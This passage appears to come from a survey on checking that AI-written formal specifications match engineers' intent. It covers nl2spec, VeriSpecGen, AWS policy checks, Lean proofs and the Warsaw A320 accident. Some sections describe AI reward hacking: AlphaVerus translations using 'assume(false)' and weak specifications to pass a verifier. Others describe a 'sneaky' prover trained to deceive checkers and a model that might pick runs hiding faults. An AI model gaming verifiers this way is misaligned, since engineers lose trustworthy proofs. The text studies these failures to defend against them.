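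The last version agrees with all three verdicts but still sets no deadline once maintenance ends. After each repair, a tool could also show traces that distinguish the old rule from the new one. The engineer would then see how the repair changed the system's behaviour, which is hard to judge from the changed symbols.

### Editing one piece of a translation

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) describes an early tool for correcting a translation piece by piece. A language model translates an English sentence into temporal logic and lists its sub-translations, each of which pairs a phrase with the matching fragment of the formula. The user can edit, delete or add pairs, and the model then translates the sentence again using the corrected list. The tool runs the model several times, shows the most common answer with a confidence score based on how many runs agree, and offers the alternatives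 in a menu.

One test sentence was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The model wrote G(a → X X b), which requires b to hold exactly two steps later. The sentence's author meant that b holds at the same step or the next one, G(a → (b or X b)). Changing only the fragment for "b must hold in the next two steps" produced the right formula.

Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be hard for a language model. Codex, a model from 2022, translated 16 of them correctly at the first attempt. It translated another 15 correctly after at most three rounds of editing, for a total of 31, or 86%. The remaining five included "Once a happened, b won't happen again". Current models would translate more of the sentences correctly at the first attempt, so the gain from editing is more informative today than the totals.

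Cosler and colleagues appear to have done the editing themselves, working toward the experts' formulas. An engineer with no training in logic has no such formulas to work toward and can't write "b or X b". ARTEMIS, a later tool, replaces this editing with questions about example traces for each fragment.

The experts' formulas may also be wrong. One of the five unsolved sentences requires *a* to hold always, with two steps allowed for recovery, and another lets *a* be false for at most two steps. Both have the same expert formula, which requires only that *a* hold twice in a row at some point, after which it could be false forever. The formula looks like a mistake, but Cosler and colleagues would have counted a matching translation as correct.

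### Tracing a failed test to one requirement

VeriSpecGen automates the whole cycle for contracts in Lean. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* with a function that finds the most frequent element of a list. A language model first splits the description into three requirements: the list is not empty, no element occurs more often than the result, and a rule settles ties. It then writes tests for each requirement, including wrong outputs and invalid inputs, and a traceability map records which requirement each test belongs to.

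In one test, 2 is a wrong answer for [1, 2], where the two numbers tie, but the first draft of the contract accepted it. The map linked the failed test to the rule about ties, so the model rewrote that clause and kept the others. Lean then checked the new contract against the full set of tests, and a language model judged any test that Lean could not settle. Once a contract passes everything, a language model writes more tests designed to break it, and any that succeed are added to the set.

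Ye and colleagues compared this process with simpler ones on VERINA, a benchmark with its own hidden tests. Each method that includes revision had up to 25 rounds. The table gives the percentage of specifications that passed.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no revision | 59.0 | 29.3 |
| Revision guided by the model's own judgement | 72.2 | 27.0 |
| Revision guided by tests, without separate requirements | 73.8 | 20.9 |
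| VeriSpecGen without the tests designed to break the contract | 81.0 | 48.9 |
| VeriSpecGen | 86.6 | 50.3 |

A bigger Qwen model gained the most, rising 31.8 points from 36.7 to 68.5. For the smaller Qwen model in the table, revision without a link to a particular requirement was worse than no revision. Engineers may similarly get better revisions by objecting to a particular clause, which identifies what to change and what to leave alone, than by saying "This is wrong, try again," which gives the formaliser little information.

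Revision doesn't always succeed. Ye and colleagues ran the process on 11,981 programming problems to collect training data, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and allowing up to ten rounds per problem. It produced a finished specification for 6,842 of them, or 57%.

The larger weakness is that, in the benchmark runs, a program written by a language model supplied the expected output for each test. If that program broke ties in favour of the larger number, it would return 2 for [1, 2], and the process would rewrite a correct clause to match the wrong answer. Every test would then pass. Ye and colleagues leave human feedback to future work. An engineer could supply the outputs, but the process uses up to 60 tests per function, so 100 functions could need 6,000 answers, and a practical tool would have to select the few that matter.

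### Clauses that go missing

Reviewing clause by clause also assumes that the list of clauses is right. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) measured the errors at each stage. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro and descriptions of three systems, including a robot that delivers coffee. They had extracted 71 requirements from these descriptions by hand.

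- **Splitting.** Of the requirements that the model extracted, 81.8% matched one on the hand-made list fully or partly.
- **Filtering.** The model had to discard requirements that the formal language can't express. It kept 94.2% of those it should have kept.
- **Translating.** Of the resulting formulas, 77.8% had the right meaning.

Each stage started from correct input, so errors did not carry over to the next stage as they would in a real project. If the errors were independent, about 60% of the requirements would come through all three stages correctly, counting partial matches as correct.

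An engineer reviewing a list of clauses can correct a bad one but may not notice that one is missing. The filter adds to the problem because 19 of the 71 requirements could not be expressed in the chosen language, so no proof would cover them. A tool can show both kinds of gap by displaying the original document and marking every sentence that has no counterpart in the model.

### Validation obligations

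An example the engineer has approved can catch errors in later versions of a model only if somebody keeps it and runs it again. Mashkoor and colleagues make this a rule in their method for models that developers build by refinement, starting with a simple abstract version and adding detail in steps. At each step, existing tools generate proof obligations, which are formulas the developer must prove to show that the new version preserves the properties of the old one. Mashkoor and colleagues add validation obligations, which are recorded checks of the model against what people want. The model must pass these again after every refinement or change.

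Some of these checks, such as stored scenarios and temporal logic formulas, run automatically. Others need a person, as with the blinking indicators in the car project. A tool can sometimes reuse an automatic result, because a property proved for the abstract model may also hold for the detailed one or need only a small extra check. Human judgements are harder to reuse. A tool could replay the same run and skip the human review if the picture is identical, but if the picture has changed, someone has to review it again.

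The method also allows several simplified views of one system, each for a different group of people. A tool can translate a run of the detailed model into a run of a simplified view. An engineer who approved the behaviour early on can therefore inspect it again without reading all the detail that developers have added since.

Mashkoor and colleagues built a prototype that tracks which obligations the current model has met. They report that managing changes in the train control project without such records was cumbersome and error-prone. They did not measure the improvement, and they leave controlled experiments to future work.

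### Safeguarded AI and its interfaces

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this kind of review through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's teams develop tools for building world models, which are mathematical descriptions of a system and its surroundings, and for proving that the system meets its specifications. In its call for interface designers, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA asked for ways to elicit specifications from people with different stakes in a system, write models together with AI assistants, and help domain experts audit and edit them. It also asked for ways to update a model after a counterexample and to inspect sample runs once a proof is complete.

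ARIA offered a total of £14.2 million for the interfaces and the software behind them. The interface projects were to last 30 months, with a decision after 12 on whether each should continue. ARIA planned to judge them by reviews from other teams in the programme. Such reviews can show whether colleagues find an interface useful, but counting the faults that domain experts identify would be a better measure.

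The programme published a revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann argues that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to audit those most carefully. Ammann says the interface should reveal hidden assumptions and edge cases and record where each choice came from. The underlying software should also merge versions of a model by their structure, so that it can report which constraint a conflict violates and not just which lines of text differ. That could help reviewers, since G(p → v) and G(p → F v) have different meanings but differ by a single letter.

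In *Safeguarded AI*, Vilkinsons (2026), the chief executive of HASH, writes that the company leads the interface work. HASH builds simulation software, including Petrinaut, an editor and simulator for diagrams of processes that run side by side. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page reports that HASH's team has also interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply.

In ARIA's June interview *HASH* (2026), Vilkinsons describes a supply chain that looks like ten steps but has 50, with 20 branches and several procedures for handling problems. Company data often omits the decisions that shape how the chain works, because they exist only in people's heads. Designers have to decide how much to show the reviewer. A ten-step diagram is easy to approve but leaves out branches that may contain a fault, and the full diagram may overwhelm the reviewer. Ciaran Morinan, HASH's chief technology officer,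 adds that two people can talk for a long time before discovering that they mean different things by "model" or "specification".

These observations help explain why the work is hard, but neither HASH nor ARIA reports in these accounts how well domain experts find faults when using the new interfaces. Vilkinsons aimed to move from technical foundations to working with companies in safety-critical industries the following year.

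The programme has since changed direction. ARIA cancelled a planned area on machine learning and moved its £18 million into the tools. It also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application, while letting existing projects finish. Ammann reports that the tools are fully funded and that the programme ends in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists some theory projects as closed and others as active, with applications still open for cybersecurity. Security software may be a good test of the proofs, but its users are mostly programmers, so the supply-chain pilots are likely to reveal more about experts unfamiliar with formulas.

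### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) already sells a product that follows much of this process. A company uploads a document, such as its rules on parental leave, and language models turn it into logical rules and variables, which AWS calls a policy. The service then checks a chatbot's answers against the policy. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the company also receives a report with coverage and accuracy scores and links from each rule and variable to the statements it came from. A source document can have up to 50,000 characters, but the company can split a longer one and merge the results.

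The author then tests the policy in two ways, which AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* describes. The first uses scenarios that the rules allow, listed with those most likely to be wrong at the top. For example, a scenario might show a full-time employee who is eligible for leave after three months of work. An author who knows that the minimum is 12 months rejects the scenario and explains why in English. The service then proposes changes to the rules, which the author reviews before accepting. If a scenario is realistic, the author approves it, and the service saves it as a test.

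The second kind of test pairs a question and answer with an expected verdict. Unlike scenarios, it also tests the translation from English. If the service translates "2 years" as 2 months, the verdict can be wrong even if the rules are right, and the author has to improve the variable's description. AWS advises authors to check the translation first when a test fails, and to run all the tests before using the policy.

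This is close to the five steps, and the author never has to read logic. But the service generates only examples that the model allows, and these rarely expose a rule that is too strong. Suppose the service misread a sentence and wrote a rule implying that nobody on a fixed-term contract works full-time. No scenario would include a full-time employee on such a contract, and the author would have to notice that none did. Asking about such an employee would reveal the error, if the author thought to ask.

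AWS has since automated more of the author's work. *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced tests generated from the source document. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a process that works out which changes would make the policy pass its tests. These features save time, but together they could let one misreading of the document shape both the rules and the tests. A policy revised to pass a set of tests may also work for little beyond those tests. An author could guard against these problems by writing some tests personally and not using them during revision.

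A policy can also be correct but leave out a distinction that matters. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service may declare this valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

AWS advertises an accuracy of up to 99% for the checks, but this figure does not measure how often authors approve a faulty policy. There seems to be no independent evaluation of how well authors find faults using this method.

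### Effort, fatigue and drift

Splitting a model into clauses makes each decision smaller, but reviewing the clauses separately doesn't check how they interact. A model with 100 clauses has 4,950 pairs, and a fault may involve three or more clauses. A solver can search for contradictions, but consistent clauses can still together allow behavior nobody wants. For example, one rule may allow the valve to stay shut during maintenance, and another may let the operator start maintenance at any time and continue it for as long as necessary. Each sounds reasonable, but together they let an operator keep the valve shut for a year. The engineer therefore needs to see runs of the whole model as well as its separate clauses.

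Rerunning saved examples takes almost no human time unless a verdict changes, but judging new clauses and repairs is tiring. Someone who has approved 20 harmless repairs may well skim the next one. The experiments on revision can't show how serious this problem is, because nl2spec's editing stopped after three rounds and VeriSpecGen's 25 rounds involved no people. An organisation could measure it by occasionally slipping a faulty repair into the queue and recording whether the reviewer objects.

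Small errors can also build up. Suppose each round has a 2% chance of adding a fault that no saved example covers and no reviewer notices. After 30 rounds, the chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. Each repair may look fine compared with the previous version, even as the model drifts from what the engineer first agreed to. A reviewer who has not followed the revisions could periodically compare the current model with the original requirement.

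The meaning of a saved example can also shift. If v meant "the valve is open" in an early version and now means "the controller has told the valve to open", the old traces still pass, but the engineer approved something different. AWS's newer tools can automatically rewrite variable descriptions to make translations less ambiguous, so authors should check whether a new description changes what an old test means. Sometimes an example fails because the engineer's intent has changed, and then the example is out of date rather than the model. A record of who made each judgement, when and why would help the team tell which one needs updating.

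*Generative AI for Specifications*, from the formal methods company Galois, lists two problems in developing a specification over many rounds: making sure that each exchange brings the specification closer to completion, and finding good measures of success. It suggests comparing speed and bug frequency with and without the AI assistant. None of the studies discussed here followed engineers and an AI formaliser through months of changes to one model. Such a study could plant faults throughout the project and compare how many the engineers catch in the first and last weeks.

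## Which parts of the exchange the engineer has to trust

An engineer who reviews a model clause by clause still depends on software at every step. The table shows the effect of an error in each part of the exchange. The translator is whatever turns the formula into English or structured English into a formula.

| Part | What happens if it errs | Can software check its output? |
|---|---|---|
| Formaliser | The proof is about the wrong behaviour | Only in part, with tests and searches for contradictions |
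| Translator | The engineer approves a sentence that differs from the formula | Largely, if it is a program with fixed rules; not if it is a language model |
| Example generator | The engineer sees runs that don't reveal the fault | Each run, but not the choice of runs |
| Judge | A faulty model passes, or a good one goes back for needless repair | No |
| Solver | A run appears under the wrong label, or the tool misses a run that exists | A run, easily; a report that none exists, only if a proof comes with it |
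| Proof checker | A false statement passes as proved | Yes, with a second checker |

A run that the solver finds is the easiest output to check. Suppose the solver reports that reading C of the valve requirement, G(p → F v), allows a run with excess pressure at step 5 and an open valve at step 3,605. A short program can step through that run and confirm the report without knowing how the solver found it. A report that no such run exists is harder to check because it covers every possible run. Some solvers write out a proof that a separate program can check, but without one the engineer has to trust the solver.

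An AI-written explanation comes with no guarantee that it matches the formula. A second language model can compare the two, but then the engineer has to trust that model.

No machine can compare the specification with the engineer's intent. Councilman and colleagues expect even a good specification to allow more than the user wants, because people leave details out of their descriptions. The user therefore still has to check it.

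### True examples that mislead

Suppose the engineer would accept a delay of up to two seconds, and the formaliser wrote C, which has no deadline. The tool shows three runs with excess pressure at step 5. The valve opens at step 5 in the first, step 6 in the second and step 7 in the third. C allows all three, and the engineer correctly calls them acceptable. The engineer then approves C, which also lets the valve open an hour late. Rechecking the runs would not have revealed the problem, because everything the tool showed was true.

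This can happen without any bug. A solver that looks for the shortest runs will return ones with prompt openings, because a late opening needs a longer run. A search limited to ten steps can't show a long delay. A language model asked for helpful examples will probably choose ordinary ones. If its training rewarded it whenever users clicked "approve", it might favour the runs that hide a fault.

One safeguard is to have a solver pick boundary cases by a fixed procedure. For the valve, the tool could have the solver search for an allowed run in which the valve first opens more than 10 seconds after the excess pressure, then more than 100, then more than 1,000. The solver finds all three under C, but would find none if the rule set a two-second deadline. Someone still has to choose delay as the quantity to increase, and that shouldn't be the formaliser. A tool could run the same few queries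 on every timing rule, such as one for the longest delay and one for a response without its trigger.

The engineer can also write scenarios before seeing any formula, description or example, because scenarios written afterwards would tend to resemble the runs already on the screen. For instance, opening one second late is fine, but opening a minute late or staying shut is not. The tool then reports which of these the model allows. This check doesn't depend on the engineer's confidence, which was a poor guide to accuracy in the game experiments, even among experts. But it covers only the cases the engineer thinks of.

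It also helps to use separate AI models to write and describe the formal model, and to hide the requirement from the describer, as Amster and colleagues do. Both AI models may still misread the same phrase.

### Rewarding a model for verified code

A language model may write the specification, the program and the proof, and earn a reward when the verifier accepts them. It can then earn the reward by writing a better program or by writing a weaker specification, which is usually easier.

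Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) ran into this problem in *AlphaVerus* while translating verified programs from Dafny to Verus. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote many candidate translations, and the verifier checked them. Successful translations became examples in the prompts for the next round. The model never changed, but any trick that got past the verifier could spread to later translations through these examples.

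The system therefore had three filters:

- A list of forbidden text, including "assume(false)". This tells the verifier to take a falsehood as given, after which it can prove anything. Programmers use it when debugging unfinished proofs.
- A language model that compared each translation with the original program.
- An "exploit model", which tried to satisfy the translated specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. It made 32 attempts per specification. If the verifier accepted one, the system discarded the translation.

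Aggarwal and colleagues then removed the filters and ran the system on 100 programs. At first only one translation contained "assume(false)", but soon all the new ones did. The number of verified programs kept rising while the number of correct ones levelled off. Blocking that trick led to others, including trivial specifications and a rare debugging option that permits infinite loops. With the filters on, the system translated about 45% of 562 programs. It kept 247 translations and collected 579 pairs, each made up of a specification and a simple program that exploited the specification.

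A trivial program can reveal a weak specification to someone who can't read logic. One such program for C is a controller that has no pressure sensor and opens the valve for one second every hour. It satisfies C because the valve always opens within an hour of the pressure exceeding the limit, but an engineer would see at once that something is wrong.

A controller that always keeps the valve open satisfies all four readings, and some engineers would not object to it. A tool should therefore show the engineer this trivial program instead of automatically discarding the specification.

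A specification may still be too weak even if the exploit model finds nothing. For example, the earlier specification that accepts any position where a number appears in a list, instead of only the first, has no trivial solution, because a program still has to find the number. The filter that compares a translation with the original can't help an engineer who is designing something new, because there is no original.

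A stronger protection is to fix the specification first and prevent the model that writes the program and proof from changing it.

### Training models to be easier to check

Developers can also reward a model for work that others can check. In an early experiment, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. Training rewarded a larger model, the prover, for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with incorrect solutions in its "sneaky" role. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated.

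The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only correct answers, people judged the solutions more slowly and less accurately, and the solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. After the game, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as the starting model's, and more of the helpful solutions were correct. But the model solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax.

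The method worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Training became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that people found hard to check. The game also produced a model that was good at deception, and people caught fewer of its errors as training went on, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study may have been flawed.

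Kim and Lee (2026) try to avoid the legibility tax in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* by splitting the work between two models. One learns to solve the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that it is easy to check but keeps the same answer. This resembles the separation between formaliser and describer. A describer would likewise have to preserve the formula's mistakes, because a description that corrected them would mislead the engineer.

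*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person who questions a fixed model's answer and may make mistakes in the questioning. It distinguishes guarantees that hold for every strategy the model might use from those that limit only the average error. Claimcheck's detection rates are averages over a benchmark, so they don't show how well the tool would work against a formaliser that had learned to get past it.

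Kirchner and colleagues trained their models on solutions to mathematics problems, not on formal models. Their method also needs an answer key. For a formal model, the key would be the engineer's intent, which no training set contains.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the clearest case of fixing the statement before the proof. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and on 20 November 2026 he published the result as 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. They answered four questions that Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had set out for any such proof:

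- **Does the formal statement match the informal one?** The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it.
- **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched.
- **Is the proof valid?** Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

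Machines can settle the last three. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) records that one checker went through the whole proof in just over three minutes. He also confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because an extra axiom could have the same effect as "assume(false)".

A person has to answer the first question, but has very little to read. Mathlib's one-line definition of the hypothesis requires every complex number s at which the zeta function equals 0 to have a real part of ½, unless s is 1 or a negative even number. Alpöge's release also proves related results about a wider family of functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines of statements for all the results together.

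Those lines depend on definitions, and the exception for 1 shows how a definition can matter. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. The first formal version of the hypothesis lacked the exception, and two mathematicians saw that this could make the statement false. If the construction had given 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part. Since the value is not 0, the exception makes no difference.

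An engineering model can have the same kind of hidden value. If a disconnected sensor reads as 0 bar, p is false and all four valve formulas let the valve stay shut, with nothing in the formulas to alert a reader.

Some statements need far more reading. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. The strongest evidence that this statement is right is that an AI system proved it. A valid proof rules out a definition that wrongly leaves a group off the list, since the theorem would then be false, but it doesn't rule out a definition so loose that it covers extra groups, which would make the theorem weaker and possibly easier to prove.

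### When the proof checker is wrong

Proof checkers have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of the bug report. An independent checker, nanoda, had also accepted the proof, but only in a week-old version that had a different bug.

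Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is sceptical about second checkers and knows of no case where one caught a false proof that the first had accepted. De Moura replies that fooling both took two separate bugs, and concludes that using two checkers works if people keep both up to date.

Lean now comes with a checker, con-leche, that has its own proof of consistency. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the engineer must still trust the compiler and the software that runs the checker. A second version of the checker in another programming language makes it less likely that the same bug affects both. Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to (*Riemann con leche*). A weak specification is probably a bigger risk to the engineer than a faulty checker.

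### Theorems weaker than the problem

Xena gives an example of a statement that is too strong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A formal version that omits "positive" is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody can prove it, and the failure reveals the mistake. A statement that is too weak can still be proved, so the proof doesn't reveal the mistake.

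In late 2025, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI prover, on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal statement, which came from a collection described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), contained an unintended assumption that made the theorem weaker than the problem. Lean would have accepted a proof that used this assumption. Aristotle's proof happened not to need it, so the result also held for the intended problem.

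A clearer mismatch appeared in OpenAI's release of mathematics papers in October 2026. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a full proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code might assume Lean had checked the main result.

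A checked theorem doesn't show that the English argument is correct either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written one. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes how Aristotle silently repaired a gap in a draft proof by ChatGPT. The mathematicians worked out what had happened only by translating the Lean proof back into ordinary language. The repair was welcome because the theorem stayed the same. Repairing a requirement, however, changes what is being proved, so a formaliser should report every such repair to the engineer.

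*Formal Conjectures* now has 7,559 statements, and its maintainers have fixed 291 faulty ones. At least 83% of the faults arose in translating an accurate, explicit statement into Lean. The maintainers require review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics, add small test theorems to check that definitions behave as expected, and run an AI prover on the collection. Most of the prover's proofs and disproofs reveal faulty statements rather than new mathematics.

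An engineering team could copy the tests and the attempts at disproof, but the review would be harder to copy. The Riemann hypothesis has one agreed meaning, and many experts could check a single line of Lean against it. A specification for a new pressure controller may have only one reader who knows what it should mean, and that reader may not know the notation.

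## When the written requirement is not what was intended

A formal model can match a written requirement and still describe the wrong system. The text may be ambiguous, leave out what everyone in the trade knows, or rest on a false assumption about the world. The people concerned may also want different things. Back-translation and clause-by-clause review compare the model with the text, so both can miss a fault in the text.

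### Ambiguous words

The four readings of the valve requirement differ in timing, but the names of things can be ambiguous too. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the example of the seemingly clear word "flight" in an airline system. The word leaves open whether a cancelled flight is still a flight, and whether one flight can have two legs on different planes. People also disagree about what words such as "sale" and "payment" mean, and one person may use them differently at different times.

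Jackson's remedy is to build the model on a few basic terms that people can recognise reliably, and to define the other terms from those. For family relationships, "male", "female" and "parent" are enough to define "aunt" and "second cousin". Each basic term needs a designation, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines as an informal description of what a formal term means in the real world. For the valve, the designation of v might be "the position switch on the valve stem reads open". An engineer can check that sentence without knowing any logic, and it makes clear that v doesn't just mean the controller has sent a command.

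### What everyone in the trade knows

People rarely write down what their colleagues already know. In an example from Councilman and colleagues, a user asks for "a file at /some/path" without mentioning its contents, owner or permissions. The user probably has some of these details in mind, and others depend on the computer. Brun and colleagues list assumptions that apply to nearly all software, for example that it should not crash, hang or misuse memory. Because these assumptions hardly vary between programs, tools can check them automatically.

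Knowledge of a particular trade is harder to supply. An engineer might not bother to write that a relief valve should close again once the pressure has fallen, and a faithful translation of the requirement would also leave that out. In *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering*, Araújo, Araújo and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers consider such knowledge essential but have no systematic account of how to use it.

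A language model may know enough about the trade to fill some of the gaps, but it may fill them wrongly. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, summarises a talk on this by Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed at a September 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany. Castillo-Effen had people and groups of AI agents work on the same problem, designing search-and-rescue drones. The agents wrote well-formed documents but lost track of the context and settled details too early. Castillo-Effen called the results "specifictions". The people drew on unwritten knowledge and reworked the problem several times before they formalised it.

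The summary gives no figures, and newer models may do better. But an invented detail looks just like a real one in the finished model, so the formaliser should mark everything it added so that the engineer can check it.

### Assumptions about the world

Customers want something to happen in the world, but software can only read inputs and send signals. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out how the two are connected in a 1997 paper, *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*. In requirements work, Zave writes, the environment is not the most important thing but "the only thing". Jackson gives the relation as

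E, S ⊢ R

- R is the requirement: what the customer wants to be true of the world.
- S is the specification: what the machine must do at its boundary with the world.
- E is the set of assumptions about the world that hold whatever the machine does.

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S by logic alone, with no further knowledge of the world.

Jackson's example is a lift that has to stop level with a floor. The software switches off the motor when the floor's sensor comes on, which happens when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The car then rises another 8 inches, so it stops 0.25 inches below the floor. If a worn brake let it rise 10 inches instead, it would stop 1.75 inches above the floor. The software would still meet its specification and the proof would still be valid, but one of its assumptions would be false.

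Once engineers write E down, a tool can try to prove R from E and S. If it can't, an assumption may be missing, and the failed proof can help to identify it. But a proof can't show that E is true. Jackson recommends checking the assumptions with domain experts, and warns that a new system can make an assumption false after installation by changing people's habits.

### The Warsaw landing accident

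On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two people died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes how the aircraft's software delayed the braking.

Spoilers and thrust reversers help slow an A320 on the runway. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift, and thrust reversers direct engine thrust forwards. Both would be dangerous at the wrong moment in flight, so the software kept them locked until the landing gear indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The reversers unlocked only when the aircraft's weight had compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing gears. The spoilers needed either the same condition or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides.

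The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also had a strong tailwind. They tilted the aircraft to the right against a crosswind, so the right landing gear touched first.

| Seconds after first contact | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | Right main gear touches |
| 4 | 1,112 m | Crew have selected full reverse thrust |
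| 9 | 1,525 m | Left main gear registers contact; spoilers and reversers unlock |
| 11 | 1,680 m | Spoilers reach their full angle |
| 14 | 1,900 m | Reversers reach full power |
| 31 | 2,800 m | Aircraft leaves the runway at about 72 knots |

The commission does not write the logic as formulas, but a simplified version for the reversers fits Jackson's relation:

- R: the reversers are available exactly when the aircraft is on the runway.
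- S: the reversers are available exactly when both shock absorbers are compressed.
- E: both shock absorbers are compressed exactly when the aircraft is on the runway.

R follows from E and S, so a proof checker would accept the argument. One half of E, that the aircraft is on the runway if both shock absorbers are compressed, is reasonable. That half and S are enough to prove that the reversers stay locked while the aircraft is in the air. The other half, that an aircraft on the runway has both shock absorbers compressed, was false for nine seconds.

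The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident and the aircraft's design as a contributing factor. The tailwind was well over the limit of 10 knots, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. A rough calculation supports this division of blame. When the crew selected full reverse, about 1,690 metres remained. At the average deceleration the aircraft achieved, about 2.1 m/s², it would have needed about 1,700 metres to stop from its speed at that moment. The lock-out probably made the overrun much worse, but even without it the landing would have had almost no margin.

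The specification matches a sentence such as "the reversers deploy when both shock absorbers are compressed", so checking one against the other would not have revealed the problem. Example runs that showed only the shock absorbers and the reversers would not have revealed it either. The model needs a separate variable for whether the aircraft is on the runway. A solver can then leave out E and search for a run that satisfies S but breaks R. In one such run, the aircraft rolls on its right wheels with the left shock absorber extended and the reversers locked. The tool could show this run to a pilot, and a pilot who lands in crosswinds would probably say that it can happen.

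The case also shows that even a basic term such as "on the ground" needs a designation specifying what counts as being on the ground while the aircraft is still settling. At first contact, the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight, so a designer could argue that it had not yet landed, but the crew thought that both main landing gears were on the runway.

### People who want different things

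A pilot running out of runway may want to override the lock-out, while a designer may want to make it impossible for the reversers to deploy in flight. The A320's crew had no override, and the commission asked the manufacturer to study an emergency one. Reading the original requirement more carefully couldn't settle which design is better.

The PDF format is another example. Mike Dodds' *Specifications Don't Exist* (Galois, 2025) describes several years of work on formally specifying it. PDF has a well-maintained standard, but many real files break it. Users blame the PDF reader if a file won't open, so developers make their readers repair faulty files, and each reader repairs them slightly differently. The same file can therefore have two interpretations. The team could not say whether most of the files in a large collection of PDFs were good or bad. The finished specification matched neither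 what existing readers do nor what everyone agreed they should do.

If two people's intents are the sets I₁ and I₂, a system satisfies both only if all its behaviours lie in the overlap, I₁ ∩ I₂. Suppose one person requires a file reader to open a certain faulty file and the other requires it to refuse. No behaviour for that file is in the overlap, so someone with authority has to choose. Averaging several engineers' answers, or letting a tool treat one answer as a mistake, would hide the conflict.

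### Why the text cannot confirm intent

Two people can use the same words to ask for a program that removes duplicates but want different results, as in the earlier example. A method that receives only those words can't tell which result each person wants, so it can satisfy both only by luck. A better language model may guess the more common meaning more reliably, but it would still fail the person who wanted the other one.

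Lahiri argues that validating a specification is different from testing code. Code can be checked against a specification, but the intent that a specification should match exists only in the user's head. Councilman and colleagues define that intent as the set of all programs the user would accept. A computer can't test whether a program belongs to that set, and there may be no algorithm that can list its members. The user can't test a program directly either, because they don't know the programming language. Astrogator's readable query is meant to give the user something they can judge instead.

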